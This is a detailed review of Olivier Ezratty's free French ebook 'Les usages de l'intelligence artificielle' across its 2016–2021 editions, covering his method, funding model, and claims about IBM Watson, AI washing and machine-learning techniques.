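# Olivier Ezratty's free ebook "Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle" and its editions

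## The author, the 2016 forerunner and the way the ebook was made

*Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The Uses of Artificial Intelligence") is a free ebook in French by the innovation consultant Olivier Ezratty. It appeared in four editions between October 2017 and February 2021 and grew from 362 to 742 pages. Ezratty wrote it mainly for companies in any industry that wanted to know how AI works, what they could use it for and how to get started. He did not expect anyone to read all of it, and he compared it to a Chinese menu, from which readers pick what interests them, when he announced the third edition, *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2019* (2019).

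Ezratty came to AI from the software business rather than research. According to the biography in his *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle* (2016), the forerunner of the ebook, he earned an engineering degree from the École Centrale Paris and took his first job in 1985 as a software engineer at Sogitec, a subsidiary of the Dassault group. He moved to Microsoft France in 1990, launched the programming tool Visual Basic there in 1991, and became director of marketing and communication in 1998. Since 2005 he has worked as a consultant on product strategy and marketing, at first focusing on television and other digital media. In his AI texts he spends a good deal of time on how technology companies sell their products, a subject he knows from this career.

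By 2016 he was also regularly publishing very long documents for free on his blog, Opinions Libres. Every January since 2006 he had published a report on CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Ezratty's *Rapport CES 2016* (2016) ran to 338 pages. He also published a regular handbook for startup founders, and its twentieth edition, *Guide des startups 2016* (2016), had 394 pages and 48 contributors. The AI ebook adopted the format of both.

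Ezratty had no background in AI. "Je ne suis pas spécialiste de ce domaine" (I am not a specialist in this field), he wrote in March 2016 in the first article of *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle*, adding that he was learning as he went and sharing the results. When he got to neural networks, he reported that he had got lost by the fifth page of one free online textbook, despite his training as a programmer, and that he had found molecular biology and genomics much easier to get into.

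### The 2016 forerunner

The forerunner began as a series of nine blog articles, the first dated 6 March 2016. On 17 May Ezratty released them as a single 158-page document, with small additions throughout and a new part on chatbots, and announced it in *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle… en ebook* (2016). He called it a trifle next to the CES report and the startup guide. In the introduction he said he aimed to look behind the publicity, especially around the victory of DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, over a world champion at the board game Go. That victory came in mid-March, after the series had begun.

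The text opens with definitions and a history of the field, including the two "winters" in which funding and interest collapsed. Ezratty cited a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997. He thought the predictions of his own day, that machines would be cleverer than people by 2030 or 2040, could be wrong about timing too.

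The survey of techniques is followed by a chapter on IBM's Watson system and the marketing of AI. The next three chapters cover companies: American startups, startups bought by the large American technology firms, and French startups. These three chapters take up 37 pages, nearly a quarter of the document, a share that suits a market guide better than an introduction to a science. Ezratty then turns to the brain and the idea of copying its contents into a computer. He writes in one heading that copying the brain won't happen soon, "et heureusement" (and a good thing too). A long chapter then covers Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and what better processors, storage and sensors might do for AI. The last full chapter, on jobs, reviews the forecasts of mass automation and their limits, and includes a section on how to avoid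 being replaced by a robot.

The later editions repeat, almost word for word, Ezratty's argument in the opening chapter that AI is not a product and that nobody can buy "an AI program" the way they buy a word processor. Suppliers instead put together solutions for particular needs from dozens of different components, a process that was still a matter of tinkering. Since a buyer learns little from hearing that a product "uses AI", Ezratty suggested finding out whether the supplier had written new components, assembled existing ones (often free, open-source software), or only trained a ready-made model on some data.

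Three terms recur in all the versions. *Machine learning* is software that derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. To detect fraudulent card payments, for example, a machine learning system receives many past payments, with the frauds marked, and finds which combinations of features go with fraud.

*Deep learning* is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In the usual form of training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It works backwards from the output through the layers, which is why the method is called backpropagation. Many layers help because each one works on the results of the one before. In image recognition,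 the early layers respond to edges, later ones to shapes, and the last ones to whole objects such as faces.

*General AI* is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. The systems of 2016 were all "narrow" by this standard. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. Ezratty's long list of what general AI would need includes language, memory, judgement, creativity and perhaps emotions. He thought general AI was a long way off and reported forecasts for its arrival ranging from 2030 to 2100.

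The definitions above are tidier than the ones Ezratty gave at the time. He wrote that machine learning tools rely on variants of neural networks, but many do not, including the support vector machine, which he had just described. He also credited Geoffrey Hinton with formalising the concept of machine learning in 2007, about half a century after researchers started using the term; the paper Ezratty cited is about networks with several layers. In the announcement of the 2017 edition, *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017), he conceded that the earlier text contained a good number of technical errors and errors of judgement. He did not list them, so it is unclear whether he had these in mind.

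### How Ezratty argued: Watson on *Jeopardy!*

The Watson chapter best shows Ezratty's approach. In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM built a business on the win. Ezratty went back to the recordings five years later. In the third article of *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle* (2016), he wrote that Watson did not answer everything well in the episode televised on 14 February, at least early on. He compared it to a diesel engine, which starts slowly but then runs well.

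Most of his evidence, though, comes from a shorter and less well-known game, in which Watson played against the journalist Miles O'Brien and David Gondek, one of its own developers. Watson could not name the decade in which the Nazi war criminal Klaus Barbie was convicted, or the square in Dallas where Kennedy was shot. It could not give the words for a fear of worms and a fear of cats, both of which are on Wikipedia, and it failed to identify dishes from their ingredients. It was behind for the first half of the game, then pulled ahead with a run of questions on which of two capitals lies further north. The human players answered none of these, while Watson had the cities' coordinates in memory. It ended with $31,999 against $28,000 for one of the two humans.

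Ezratty concluded that IBM and its advertising agency, Ogilvy, had embellished the story, and that the performance was "pas si impressionnante que cela" (not as impressive as all that). He wrote that he would have been amazed if Watson had tried every question and crushed its opponents. He attributed its limits partly to its design because, for speed, Watson held all its documents, some 200 million pages, in working memory and did not search the internet during play. He acknowledged that IBM could probably have removed such limits since then, given the means.

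I would not lean on this argument as it stands.

The close score comes from the practice game; in the televised match, Watson finished with more than three times the total of either champion. Answering every question is not a fair test either, because a wrong answer in *Jeopardy!* costs money and a good player stays silent when unsure. Ezratty also wavered on how Watson received the questions. He wondered whether faulty speech recognition explained the missed words, then mentioned having read that people entered the questions by hand. In three places he wrote "Jeopardy" where he meant Watson, and the ebook repeats this error from the blog.

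Ezratty's account of the product that IBM sold afterwards was more reliable. By 2016 Watson was a set of online services for programmers, with one each for converting documents, sorting customers' questions by type, running scripted dialogues and searching for answers. Anyone who wanted a Watson application still had to write code, prepare content and fit the parts together. Ezratty found the range rather narrow, because it focused on conversational software and had nothing for images or robots. He also noticed that IBM kept using the same few case studies in its marketing, above all its advice system for cancer treatment. He still admired Watson as a piece of business, because IBM had made a very complicated subject look simple.

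### Squirrel and nuts

Ezratty explained how he put these books together in the announcement of the second edition, *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2018* (2018). He called it the "écureuil-noisettes" (squirrel and nuts) method. He collects news items on the subject over the months and works through them when he starts writing. He then searches databases of startups and scientific papers, university courses from around the world, analysts' reports and videos for what the news missed. He gathered more than 1,500 documents this way for the 2018 edition.

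For the following edition, Ezratty saved links from late November 2018 and updated the existing text between early August and 18 November 2019, the day he published it. He blamed this method for the growing length of the books, which makes sense because each year brings more material to add. He also admitted that his collection missed some things. A collection that starts from the news will tend to favour whatever companies chose to announce, and his further searches can only partly make up for that.

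Only a few volunteers read the drafts, which is a small number for books of this size. Ezratty thanked four of them in 2018, including the AI researcher Françoise Soulié Fogelman, and two in 2019. *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2021* (2021), the last edition, has 742 pages and again credits four. The 2016 CES report was less than half as long but had fourteen proofreaders, including the telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel.

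After publication, readers reported mistakes at Ezratty's invitation, and he corrected the PDF in a "silent release", meaning that he replaced the file without announcing it. He had kept a log of revisions at the end of his CES report, but he did not promise one in the announcements of the AI editions. Two copies of the "2019 edition" may therefore differ slightly, which makes it harder to quote reliably.

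All the editions were free and electronic only. Readers who wanted paper had to print the book themselves or pay a printing service. The forerunner and the 2017 edition also came in the epub format for e-readers, but in 2018 Ezratty replaced the epub version with a compressed PDF because the denser page layout did not suit epub. The forerunner carried a Creative Commons licence that let anyone share it, provided they named the author and did not sell or change it.

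### A free text and paid talks

Ezratty had explained how he funded this work when he announced the CES report, which he called his giant business card. The report was free, but companies whose staff had no time to read 338 pages paid him to summarise it in a talk or to advise them on their products. These fees financed the next report. He accepted no advertising, and he argued that his assignments were too short for any client to gain control over what he wrote.

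Ezratty applied the same model to AI and added a training course. At the end of the 2017 announcement, in a section he jokingly labelled a page of advertising, he said he was becoming a trainer. Capgemini Institut, the training arm of the IT services group Capgemini, would run a two-day course covering much the same material as the ebook, with exercises in choosing AI projects for a company. The first session was on 27 and 28 November 2017, five weeks after the book came out.

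A year later Ezratty wrote that the discipline of writing the book had given him the material for the course, which he was teaching about four times a year, and for his many talks. He said all this had encouraged him to produce a new edition. He listed the sessions of 15–16 November and 10–11 December 2018 as sold out and gave four more dates for 2019, including the first session in Lyon. The page does not include the number of places per session, so the size of the demand is unclear. Companies could also order anything from a lecture to three days of training, adapted to their industry. The course was still running when the last edition appeared in 2021.

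The independence argument is convincing up to a point. The clients in Ezratty's 2016 biography are mostly broadcasters, telecoms operators, banks and insurers, which are more likely to buy AI than to sell it and had good reason to want a sceptical guide. Capgemini is different because it earns money from corporate technology projects, including AI. But Ezratty was open about the connection, and advertised the course on the same pages where readers downloaded the book.

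## The 2017 edition and its eight parts

Ezratty released the first edition of *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* on 19 October 2017, seventeen months after the forerunner. In the announcement, he complained that discussion of AI centred on politics, fears of a jobs "Armageddon" and fantasies about the singularity, a predicted point at which machines become more intelligent than humans and change becomes unforeseeable. Meanwhile, startups were rushing into the field, and large companies were all wondering what to do about it. He wanted to "revenir au présent" (come back to the present) and help companies get the most out of existing AI. A year later, he described the book as "pratico-pratique", roughly "strictly practical".

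Ezratty also needed to update his material because the forerunner contained errors, which he admitted, and the market had changed since mid-2016. It was easier to see how software publishers, cloud providers and startups put their systems together, and a market for specialised AI chips was emerging, from data centres to smartphones.

Three weeks before the release, Ezratty published a long and rather angrier article on Opinions Libres, *Douze mythes de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017) ("Twelve myths of artificial intelligence"). He called it a chance to let off steam and said at the end that it was a teaser for the ebook. In it, he disputed the story that AI would predict the times and places of crimes in London. He found that the software estimated whether suspects in custody in Durham, more than 300 km away, would reoffend. He wrote that you have to check nearly everything in every announcement.

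The announcement consists mostly of questions, listed part by part. The article has Ezratty's answers to a good many of them.

### From the schools of AI to the company project

The first three of the eight parts cover the technical foundations. Part one covers the main schools of AI, where the name came from, why nobody agrees on its meaning, and how the field got from the 1950s through two AI winters to the current boom. According to the article, John McCarthy launched the name in 1955 as a marketing label to attract attention when he proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ezratty thought it was still having that effect. He added that some people reserve the term for what machines cannot do yet, so a technique no longer counts as AI once someone explains it.

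Part two covers the building blocks of AI: machine learning, the many variants of deep learning, and expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write based on specialists' knowledge. Ezratty asks why people talk about expert systems much less than in the 1980s. He also asks whether general AI is a fantasy, why most of the programming tools are open source, and how to program an AI application.

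Part three covers computing infrastructure, including Moore's law, sensors and connected objects, the division of work between the cloud and the device, and the chips that AI developers had started to use. Many of these were GPUs, graphics processors that do many simple calculations at once. Ezratty called others "neuromorphic". Engineers usually keep that word for chips that imitate how biological neurons fire, such as Intel's Loihi, but he also applied it to Google's TPU, which multiplies matrices quickly.

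Part four covers generic uses of AI, which are found in any industry: images, language and speech, robotics, marketing, human resources and cybersecurity. Part five covers uses in specific sectors, with case studies from transport, health, finance, insurance, retail, media, tourism, farming, law, education, public services, and defence and intelligence. Ezratty asks why some of these markets are more active than others and how startups help established companies innovate in them. A manager at an insurer could turn directly to the insurance cases, which was harder to do in the forerunner because it covered companies in three chapters.

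Part six now covers those companies. It describes the strategies of the GAFAMI (French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM) and of firms such as Salesforce and Oracle, and then turns to startups, especially French ones. Ezratty also asks how to detect AI washing, the practice of presenting a product as AI when it uses little or none. Part seven is about society, mainly jobs, and in it he asks why forecasts contradict each other so badly. Part eight is for companies that have decided to adopt AI, and covers strategy, good practice, skills, organisation and the future of the software developer's job.

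The order of the last three parts is slightly odd. A manager reads about suppliers, then about whether AI is about to cause massive job losses, and only then about how to organise a project. Parts six and eight belong together, and the society part would make a more natural ending.

### Nothing to buy off the shelf

Ezratty repeated the forerunner's claim that AI is an assembly of components rather than a product, and most of the practical advice depends on this claim. Some of these components capture sound and images, while others interpret the input, process language, or search large databases and knowledge bases.

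An automated telephone helpline might use one component to turn the caller's speech into text, another to identify the request, a third to look up the contract, and a fourth to turn the reply into speech. Each may come from a different supplier, and each can fail separately. If the first gets a name wrong, the third will fetch the wrong contract, however good it is. Medical software can also combine several methods. According to the Opinions Libres article, analysing an electrocardiogram sometimes takes a good half-dozen of them for a full diagnosis.

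In part six, Ezratty asked how much of an offer consists of product and how much of services and data. A buyer should want the answer before signing, because the costs of services and data tend to continue after the software is in place. On recruitment, Ezratty wrote that looking for "an AI expert" had become like asking for "an expert in software", since the field now contained so many specialities.

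Ezratty described the craft as being in "l'âge de pierre" (the Stone Age). It follows that a demonstration on the supplier's data proves little, and that a company should expect to pay for some failed attempts.

The claim was a bit too strong even in 2017, when anyone could use a finished translation service without assembling anything, and it is weaker now. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of software that recommends cancer treatments. In fifteen, researchers simply gave the cases to large language models, mostly versions of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. The results were very uneven, but a hospital can now subscribe to something much like an AI program. Connecting it safely to patient records still takes the kind of integration work Ezratty described.

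### Algorithms, data and machines

The first six of the twelve myths show how Ezratty taught the technical side. The other six, on subjects such as general AI and the power of the GAFAMI, are closer to the social debates.

Ezratty began by partly agreeing with the belief that AI algorithms had not changed in twenty years and that all recent progress came from faster machines and more data. Outside deep learning, the methods for classifying and predicting were one or two decades old. But deep learning had kept changing since 2006. For example, networks had been able to label several objects in one picture efficiently only since 2015, and many new designs for image recognition appeared in 2016. Researchers published their work openly, and programmers could reproduce it fairly easily with free tools such as TensorFlow.

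His examples from language processing are weaker. Without going into detail, he listed seven abbreviations for networks with a memory, which take account of the words around a word. Two are training methods rather than kinds of network, and the best known, LSTM, dates from 1997, twenty years before the article. He did not mention a much better example, the transformer, the design behind the large language models of the following decade, which Google researchers had published in June 2017.

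Ezratty also argued that AI includes more than machine learning and deep learning. He thought the best systems often combined deep learning with older techniques, such as logic programming and engines that apply written rules. He pointed out that the "deep" in deep learning doesn't refer to depth of thought. A deep network represents the objects it processes statistically, without understanding what they mean.

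Ezratty argued that AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, and produces little if any one is missing. He therefore rejected the view that data matters most. He knew of studies in which adding data helped more than improving the algorithm, but said the algorithm in those studies was already good. He also distinguished faster training from better recognition, which people tend to confuse. A new algorithm may only shorten training, without enabling the finished system to recognise more images. More data can improve recognition, but it lengthens training.

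### Why training is slow and running is fast

Many people in 2017 imagined that AI taught itself, more or less instantly. Ezratty answered with the example of a convolutional network, the standard type for recognising images at the time, which scans a picture with small filters to pick out local patterns. Suppose it has to recognise cats. Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. The software feeds the network a photograph that someone has already labelled "cat" or "no cat".
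2. The network calculates an answer using its current weights, which are random at the start.
3. An algorithm compares the answer with the label and slightly adjusts the weights. There may be millions of them.
4. The software moves on to the next photograph and, at the end of the collection, starts again from the beginning.

People have to supervise all this. Data scientists choose the network's size and layout, test it, adjust it and train it again, and each attempt can take days. Ezratty called the idea of a self-taught system "une vue de l'esprit", a figment of the imagination.

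Running the trained network is much simpler. The software loads the fixed weights and passes a new photograph through the network once, with no label to compare the result against.

Some round numbers, which are not Ezratty's, illustrate the gap. With a million photographs and fifty rounds of training, the network processes 50 million photographs. Adjusting the weights takes about twice as much calculation as producing the answer, so the whole training takes as much calculation as recognising 150 million photographs. A machine that recognises one photograph in a hundredth of a second would need about 17 days to complete the training, which is within Ezratty's range of hours to weeks.

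This difference explains why two of that autumn's phone chips, Huawei's Kirin 970 and Apple's A11 (used in the iPhone 8 and X), had small new sections for neural networks. These sections were far too weak for serious training, but they could run networks that developers had trained on big servers, for instance to recognise speech. Copying a trained network takes almost no effort, so a network trained once can run on millions of phones.

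Ezratty also counted human knowledge as part of the training time. Medical imaging systems depend on years of research by thousands of specialists, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had used 150,000 games by the best players. He called AI a "free rider" on this work. The Go example is weaker than the medical one, because in the week the ebook came out, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had become stronger than the earlier versions by playing only against itself.

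Ezratty argued that AI is not practically free, because training it is expensive. Consumer services look free because advertisers pay for them, whether or not they use AI. A company doing its own training might need a server like Nvidia's DGX-1, which cost $129,000. Prices for such machines kept falling, but AI systems needed more and more computing power, and Ezratty reckoned that the two trends roughly cancelled out. He said the work also took a lot of data scientists' time, but gave no figure for it. AI does not have to be free to compete with people, however. He wrote that it would already be a revolution if AI cost a tenth as much as a human doing the same work.

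### Watson for Oncology

The sixth myth was that IBM's Watson would replace cancer doctors. "En fait, pas encore!" (Actually, not yet!), Ezratty wrote on Opinions Libres. Hospitals were not using Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, widely enough for anyone to measure its benefits. Ezratty gave three reasons for the slow progress.

First, Watson relied on published research, much of which is unreliable. Ezratty cited a 2012 article that reported a failure to reproduce 90% of 53 major cancer studies, and noted that negative results often go unpublished. Second, cancers have many interacting causes, and too few patients have complete genetic and medical records for statistics to be very informative about any one person. Third, pilot projects were laborious, and doctors were slow to change their habits.

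The first reason does not match how the system worked. Ezratty recommended an investigation by the health news site STAT, also published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017). STAT's reporters found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Watson searched the literature only for background material to show alongside the recommendations. Bad studies could still distort its advice through the doctors who had read them, but the more direct problem was that hospitals abroad were getting one American hospital's preferences. Also, the 2012 article was about preclinical research, which comes before any trial on patients.

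STAT's evidence supports the second reason. Lynda Chin, who had led a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was not a very big number. MD Anderson had shelved that project after spending $60 million. The third reason, slow habits, understates the problems with Watson itself. A Danish hospital decided not to buy it after finding that its advice matched the hospital's own doctors' decisions in about 33% of cases.

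Later studies confirmed that Watson for Oncology's agreement with doctors depended heavily on the place. Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of the system and reported agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%, though one study they list has a lower figure, 11.9%, for 42 stomach cancer patients in China. In South Korea, agreement on advanced bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the health system began to reimburse newer drugs, because Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. Even high agreement would not have shown that Watson improved on doctors' decisions.

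According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), STAT later reported, based on internal IBM documents, that some recommendations had been unsafe or incorrect. IBM disputed parts of the reporting.

IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology on 7 January 2022, as Duwe, Mercier and colleagues (2024) report in *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*. They blame, among other things, its trouble reading medical records and its reliance on American guidelines and a single hospital. Two weeks later IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to an investment firm, Francisco Partners (2022), which did not disclose the price. Ridley (2022), in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, wrote that the price was reportedly more than $1 billion and that IBM kept the core Watson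 technology. By July the business had been renamed Merative (Imaging Technology News, 2022).

In 2017, Ezratty had made one exception for medical image analysis, where he thought Watson and its competitors were already very effective, though he gave no figures. The sale also included IBM's imaging software.

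## What changed in the 2018, 2019 and 2021 editions

Each edition was longer than the one before, although the growth slowed after 2017.

| Version | Date | Pages | Growth | Formats | Web links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forerunner | 17 May 2016 | 158 | – | PDF, epub | not given |
| 2017 edition | 19 October 2017 | 362 | 129% | PDF, epub | not given |
| 2018 edition | 15 November 2018 | 522 | 44% | PDF, compressed PDF | 1,563 |
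| 2019 edition | 18 November 2019 | 624 | 20% | PDF, compressed PDF | 2,380 |
| 2021 edition | 23 February 2021 | 742 | 19% | PDF, compressed PDF | about 3,000 |

Ezratty used smaller type in the 2018 edition to keep it under 600 pages. At the old type size, it would have been at least 65% longer than the 2017 edition.

The link counts are also slightly inconsistent. Ezratty put the increase in 2019 at 768 links, or 49%, but his totals differ by 817, or 52%. He may have calculated the increase before adding the last few links. The number of links grew faster than the number of pages, rising from about three per page in 2018 to four in 2021.

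### 2018: more industries and a part on data

Ezratty called the 2018 edition "une refonte assez complète" (a fairly complete overhaul). Data now had its own part, covering its sources, the public data available to companies and ways to avoid bias. He announced eight parts but listed nine, apparently because he forgot to update the total.

The number of pages on applications doubled. Ezratty added accounting to the generic applications, and construction, utilities, telecoms, luxury and fashion, consulting, and education to the sector applications. He had already listed education in 2017, so he may have meant that he now covered it more fully. He concluded from these cases that no industry was escaping AI. But given how he collected them, the doubling is better evidence that projects were announced than that they succeeded.

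The part on AI companies shrank because Ezratty moved many of the startups into the earlier parts. A hospital manager could now find health startups next to the health applications. In 2018 he also replaced that part's 2017 question about how to detect AI washing with one about how to assess what a startup's AI adds. The new question is more useful to a buyer because a product can contain real AI that makes no difference to its value.

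Two of the technical additions deal with problems companies face when they use AI on sensitive matters. One is *explainable AI*, a set of methods for finding why a model gave a particular answer. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, an analyst can change the applicant's income, age and debts one at a time and see which change affects the score most. The answer is approximate because these factors interact, but it gives the bank something to check.

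*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted records to an outside AI service and get back an encrypted result that only the hospital could read. Here is a toy example, which is not Ezratty's. Suppose encrypting a number means cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. An outsider who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting 8, the product of the original numbers, also gives 17, so the outsider has found the encrypted product without knowing either number. Practical systems must also handle addition and resist attack, which makes them far more complicated and much slower than ordinary calculation.

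Some of Ezratty's other choices have aged less well. The new techniques he named included capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Geoffrey Hinton's team had published in 2017 and that few people ended up using. He did not mention transformers in the announcement, although Google researchers had published BERT, an influential transformer language model, the month before.

Ezratty added material on ethics and on geopolitics, where he asked whether China was going to "invade" France with its AI. On the debate about French startups, he wrote that France was "un pays intermédiaire" (a middle-ranking country) and should stop comparing itself with the United States and China, because AI did not change the position of its digital industry much. He also described the rear-view mirror bias, in which predictions rely so heavily on past data that they perpetuate the past. A recruitment model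 trained on a company's previous hires has this problem even if every record is accurate. He also added a section on intellectual property for companies adopting AI.

### Do startups fake their AI?

In March 2019, newspapers reported that 40% of Europe's AI startups did not use any AI. The figure came from *The State of AI 2019* (2019), a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. Ezratty had looked at a great many startups for the ebook and found some that oversold their AI, but far fewer than 40%, especially among those with funding and customers. He checked the claim and published the results as *Les startups font-elles de la fausse IA ?* (2019) ("Are startups faking AI?").

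He dated the report to February, but Barclays, the bank that partnered on it, announced it on 5 March in *New research from MMC Ventures identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’* (2019).

The famous figure comes from one paragraph on page 99. MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 countries and found evidence that AI was material to what the company offered in about 60% of cases (1,580 companies). Journalists then described the others as startups without AI. That goes further than MMC did, because a company can use AI for something minor, or without leaving evidence that an outsider can find. The 60% is also rounded up from 56%, so MMC found no evidence that AI was material for 44% of the companies.

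Ezratty's best objection was that MMC had published neither the list of startups nor the criteria for rejecting them. According to Information Age's *40% of Europe’s artificial intelligence start-ups found to lack AI*, MMC relied on public information and interviews with executives. Ezratty explained why a startup's public information is a poor guide to its technology. Accelerators teach founders to talk about business value and leave out the technology. Many founders also prefer to hide that they use standard methods from free software, and others are waiting for a patent. He wrote that a medical imaging startup, for example, would not tell customers that it chains together one well-known network to outline objects, another to identify them, and a classifier to detect tumours.

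Ezratty had the same difficulty with startups that MMC had chosen to showcase. He struggled to identify the AI in SenSat, whose software helps manage construction sites, and he challenged his readers to find it in StoryStream's description of its tool for selling cars. Both may well have used AI. If so, an outside reviewer could easily have wrongly classified companies like them as not using it.

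Some of the claims may also not have come from the startups themselves. According to HEC Paris, a French business school, MMC's head of research, David Kelnar, pointed out that third-party analytics websites often applied the AI label. A startup that never called itself an AI company has not faked anything, but it has a reason not to correct the mistake, because companies with the label can attract 15 to 50% more funding than other technology firms.

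Ezratty's argument about France is much weaker, because it compares a screened list of startups with an unscreened one. MMC counted 217 French AI startups, while France is AI, an initiative to promote the sector, listed 335. Ezratty concluded that MMC had under-sampled France, perhaps to make Britain look better. But MMC's numbers for the 13 countries add up to exactly 1,580, the total that passed its test, so the 217 include only the French startups that passed. If French startups passed at the average rate, MMC began with about 390 of them, more than France is AI listed. Ezratty did say that he had been through the 335 several times and that few of them made false claims about AI, but he gave no count.

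He also accused MMC of defining AI in a way that left out half the field, *symbolic AI*, in which programs apply explicit rules. Ezratty listed things symbolic AI could do and deep learning generally could not at the time, such as proving a geometry theorem or making a self-driving car obey the highway code. A car that learned the code by watching drivers would also learn their bad habits. The geometry example is out of date, since language models now prove far harder theorems. The accusation also goes too far, because MMC called rule-based programs "basic AI" and noted that not all AI is machine learning. MMC was dismissive of rules, but nothing in the report shows that its reviewers rejected startups for using them.

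Lastly, Ezratty read the report as marketing for MMC's fund and, in the middle of Brexit, for British startups. Of the 14 startups profiled, 13 were British, and MMC had invested in seven. His reading is plausible, as the introduction invites AI companies to get in touch about funding. But the report's figure could still be correct even if the report was marketing, so his criticism of the missing criteria matters more.

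Ezratty acknowledged that AI washing exists and thought it was most common among startups that had not yet raised seed money. He knew that some startups used a fashionable technology they did not need because it helped them find investors. He was harsher about robots. He wrote that Boston Dynamics operated its robots with a game controller in demonstrations, and that Hanson Robotics partly scripted the conversations of its humanoid robot Sophia. Both companies' robots contained some real AI, but he called the way the companies presented it "une énorme tromperie" (an enormous deception).

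The most practical part of the article describes how to examine a startup. Ezratty wanted at least one founder to be a technical director with experience in AI, and he distrusted business school graduates who planned to outsource all their programming. He also considered where the startup's data came from. A startup that trains its system on data from outside its customers can sell the same product to everyone, but if it needs each customer's own data, every sale may become a separate project, with the costs of a consulting firm. Bad data can also ruin a system built with the latest tools. Ezratty now gave bad data as a reason for Watson's failures in cancer care, which is closer to STAT's findings than his 2017 explanation was.

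Ezratty could often guess the technique from a product's inputs and outputs. He expected simple machine learning methods for a problem with only a few variables, and a small neural network for one with a few dozen. Images, speech and language needed deep learning, and a robot or chatbot would usually also have a set of written rules. This is a useful first check, but the kind of data is a better guide than the number of variables. For example, programmers often use decision trees rather than neural networks on tables with hundreds of columns.

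Most startups assembled the same free components, so Ezratty thought the winners would usually be those that reached the right customers quickly. They were hard to judge on results because many were still running pilot projects and had no customers who could vouch for the product at scale. He ended by warning readers about articles that begin with "studies say" and about the biases in critiques like his own.

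### 2019: an age of "relative maturity"

When Ezratty announced the third edition that November, he matched each version of the book to a stage in the market. The forerunner had introduced AI as the wave of media coverage began. The 2017 edition came out while companies were discovering AI and organising their ideas about it, and the 2018 edition drew on the experience of companies that had tried it. By 2019, he wrote, AI had reached "un âge de relative maturité", and companies faced "l'hyperchoix", an excess of options.

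The scheme's last stage is a better description of what suppliers were offering than of what companies were doing. MMC Ventures quoted a survey by the research firm Gartner, published in January 2019, in which 14% of 2,882 respondents said their organisation had already deployed AI. Another 23% planned to do so within twelve months. Even if they all did, nearly two-thirds of the organisations would still have had no AI in use by the end of the year.

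Ezratty updated nearly every part of the book. He added graph neural networks to the algorithms it covers. These networks work on data about things and the links between them, such as bank accounts and the payments between them. Each account starts with a few numbers that describe it. In each round of calculation, the network updates an account's numbers using the numbers of accounts linked to it by payments. After several rounds, an account's numbers also reflect the accounts around it, so an ordinary-looking account that deals with known fraudsters will stand out.

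He also substantially revised the pages on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which create images. In a GAN, one network turns random numbers into pictures, and a second tries to tell these pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the first network to fool the second more often, and the second to make fewer mistakes. In the MMC report, Ezratty had come across the London startup Synthesia, which used generative networks to alter actors' lip movements in films to match the dubbed speech. He found this both interesting and disturbing. The new edition also had more on art and fake news.

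Ezratty also wrote more about how companies label data, which matters because a network trained on wrong labels will reproduce the errors. He added a section on "AIOps", software that monitors a company's computer systems, and some tips on financing AI projects. The chapters on aviation, retail, farming and scientific research changed significantly.

In the part on society, Ezratty extended the coverage of geopolitics to Estonia, Taiwan and Singapore and reviewed how far the French state had carried out the proposals of the Villani report. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had led a six-month government mission on AI and delivered the report in March 2018. The text on the government website Vie publique shows that the mission consulted scientists, officials, entrepreneurs, journalists and science fiction writers, and printed some of the writers' stories. A yearly edition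 is a good place to follow up on such a report, because government plans get less attention a year after they are announced. Ezratty did not give his verdict in the announcement of the edition.

### 2021 and the end of the series

The fourth edition came out fifteen months after the third, instead of the usual twelve or so. Ezratty again revised almost everything, but his list of the main changes is much shorter. It includes a large update on AI chips, new parts on big data and AI's energy use, and sections on shipping, the Covid-19 pandemic and battery development.

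He also added an explanation of the terms *batch*, *iteration* and *epoch*. Training software usually adjusts a neural network's weights after a group of examples, called a batch, rather than after each one. Each adjustment is an iteration, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. With a million photographs and batches of 100, an epoch takes 10,000 iterations.

The section on federated learning covers a way to train a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Several hospitals could use it as follows:

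1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records.
3. The hospitals send back the changes in the weights, but not the records.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts again.

This addresses the same worry as homomorphic encryption and takes much less computation. But an attacker can sometimes work out details of the records from the changes in the weights.

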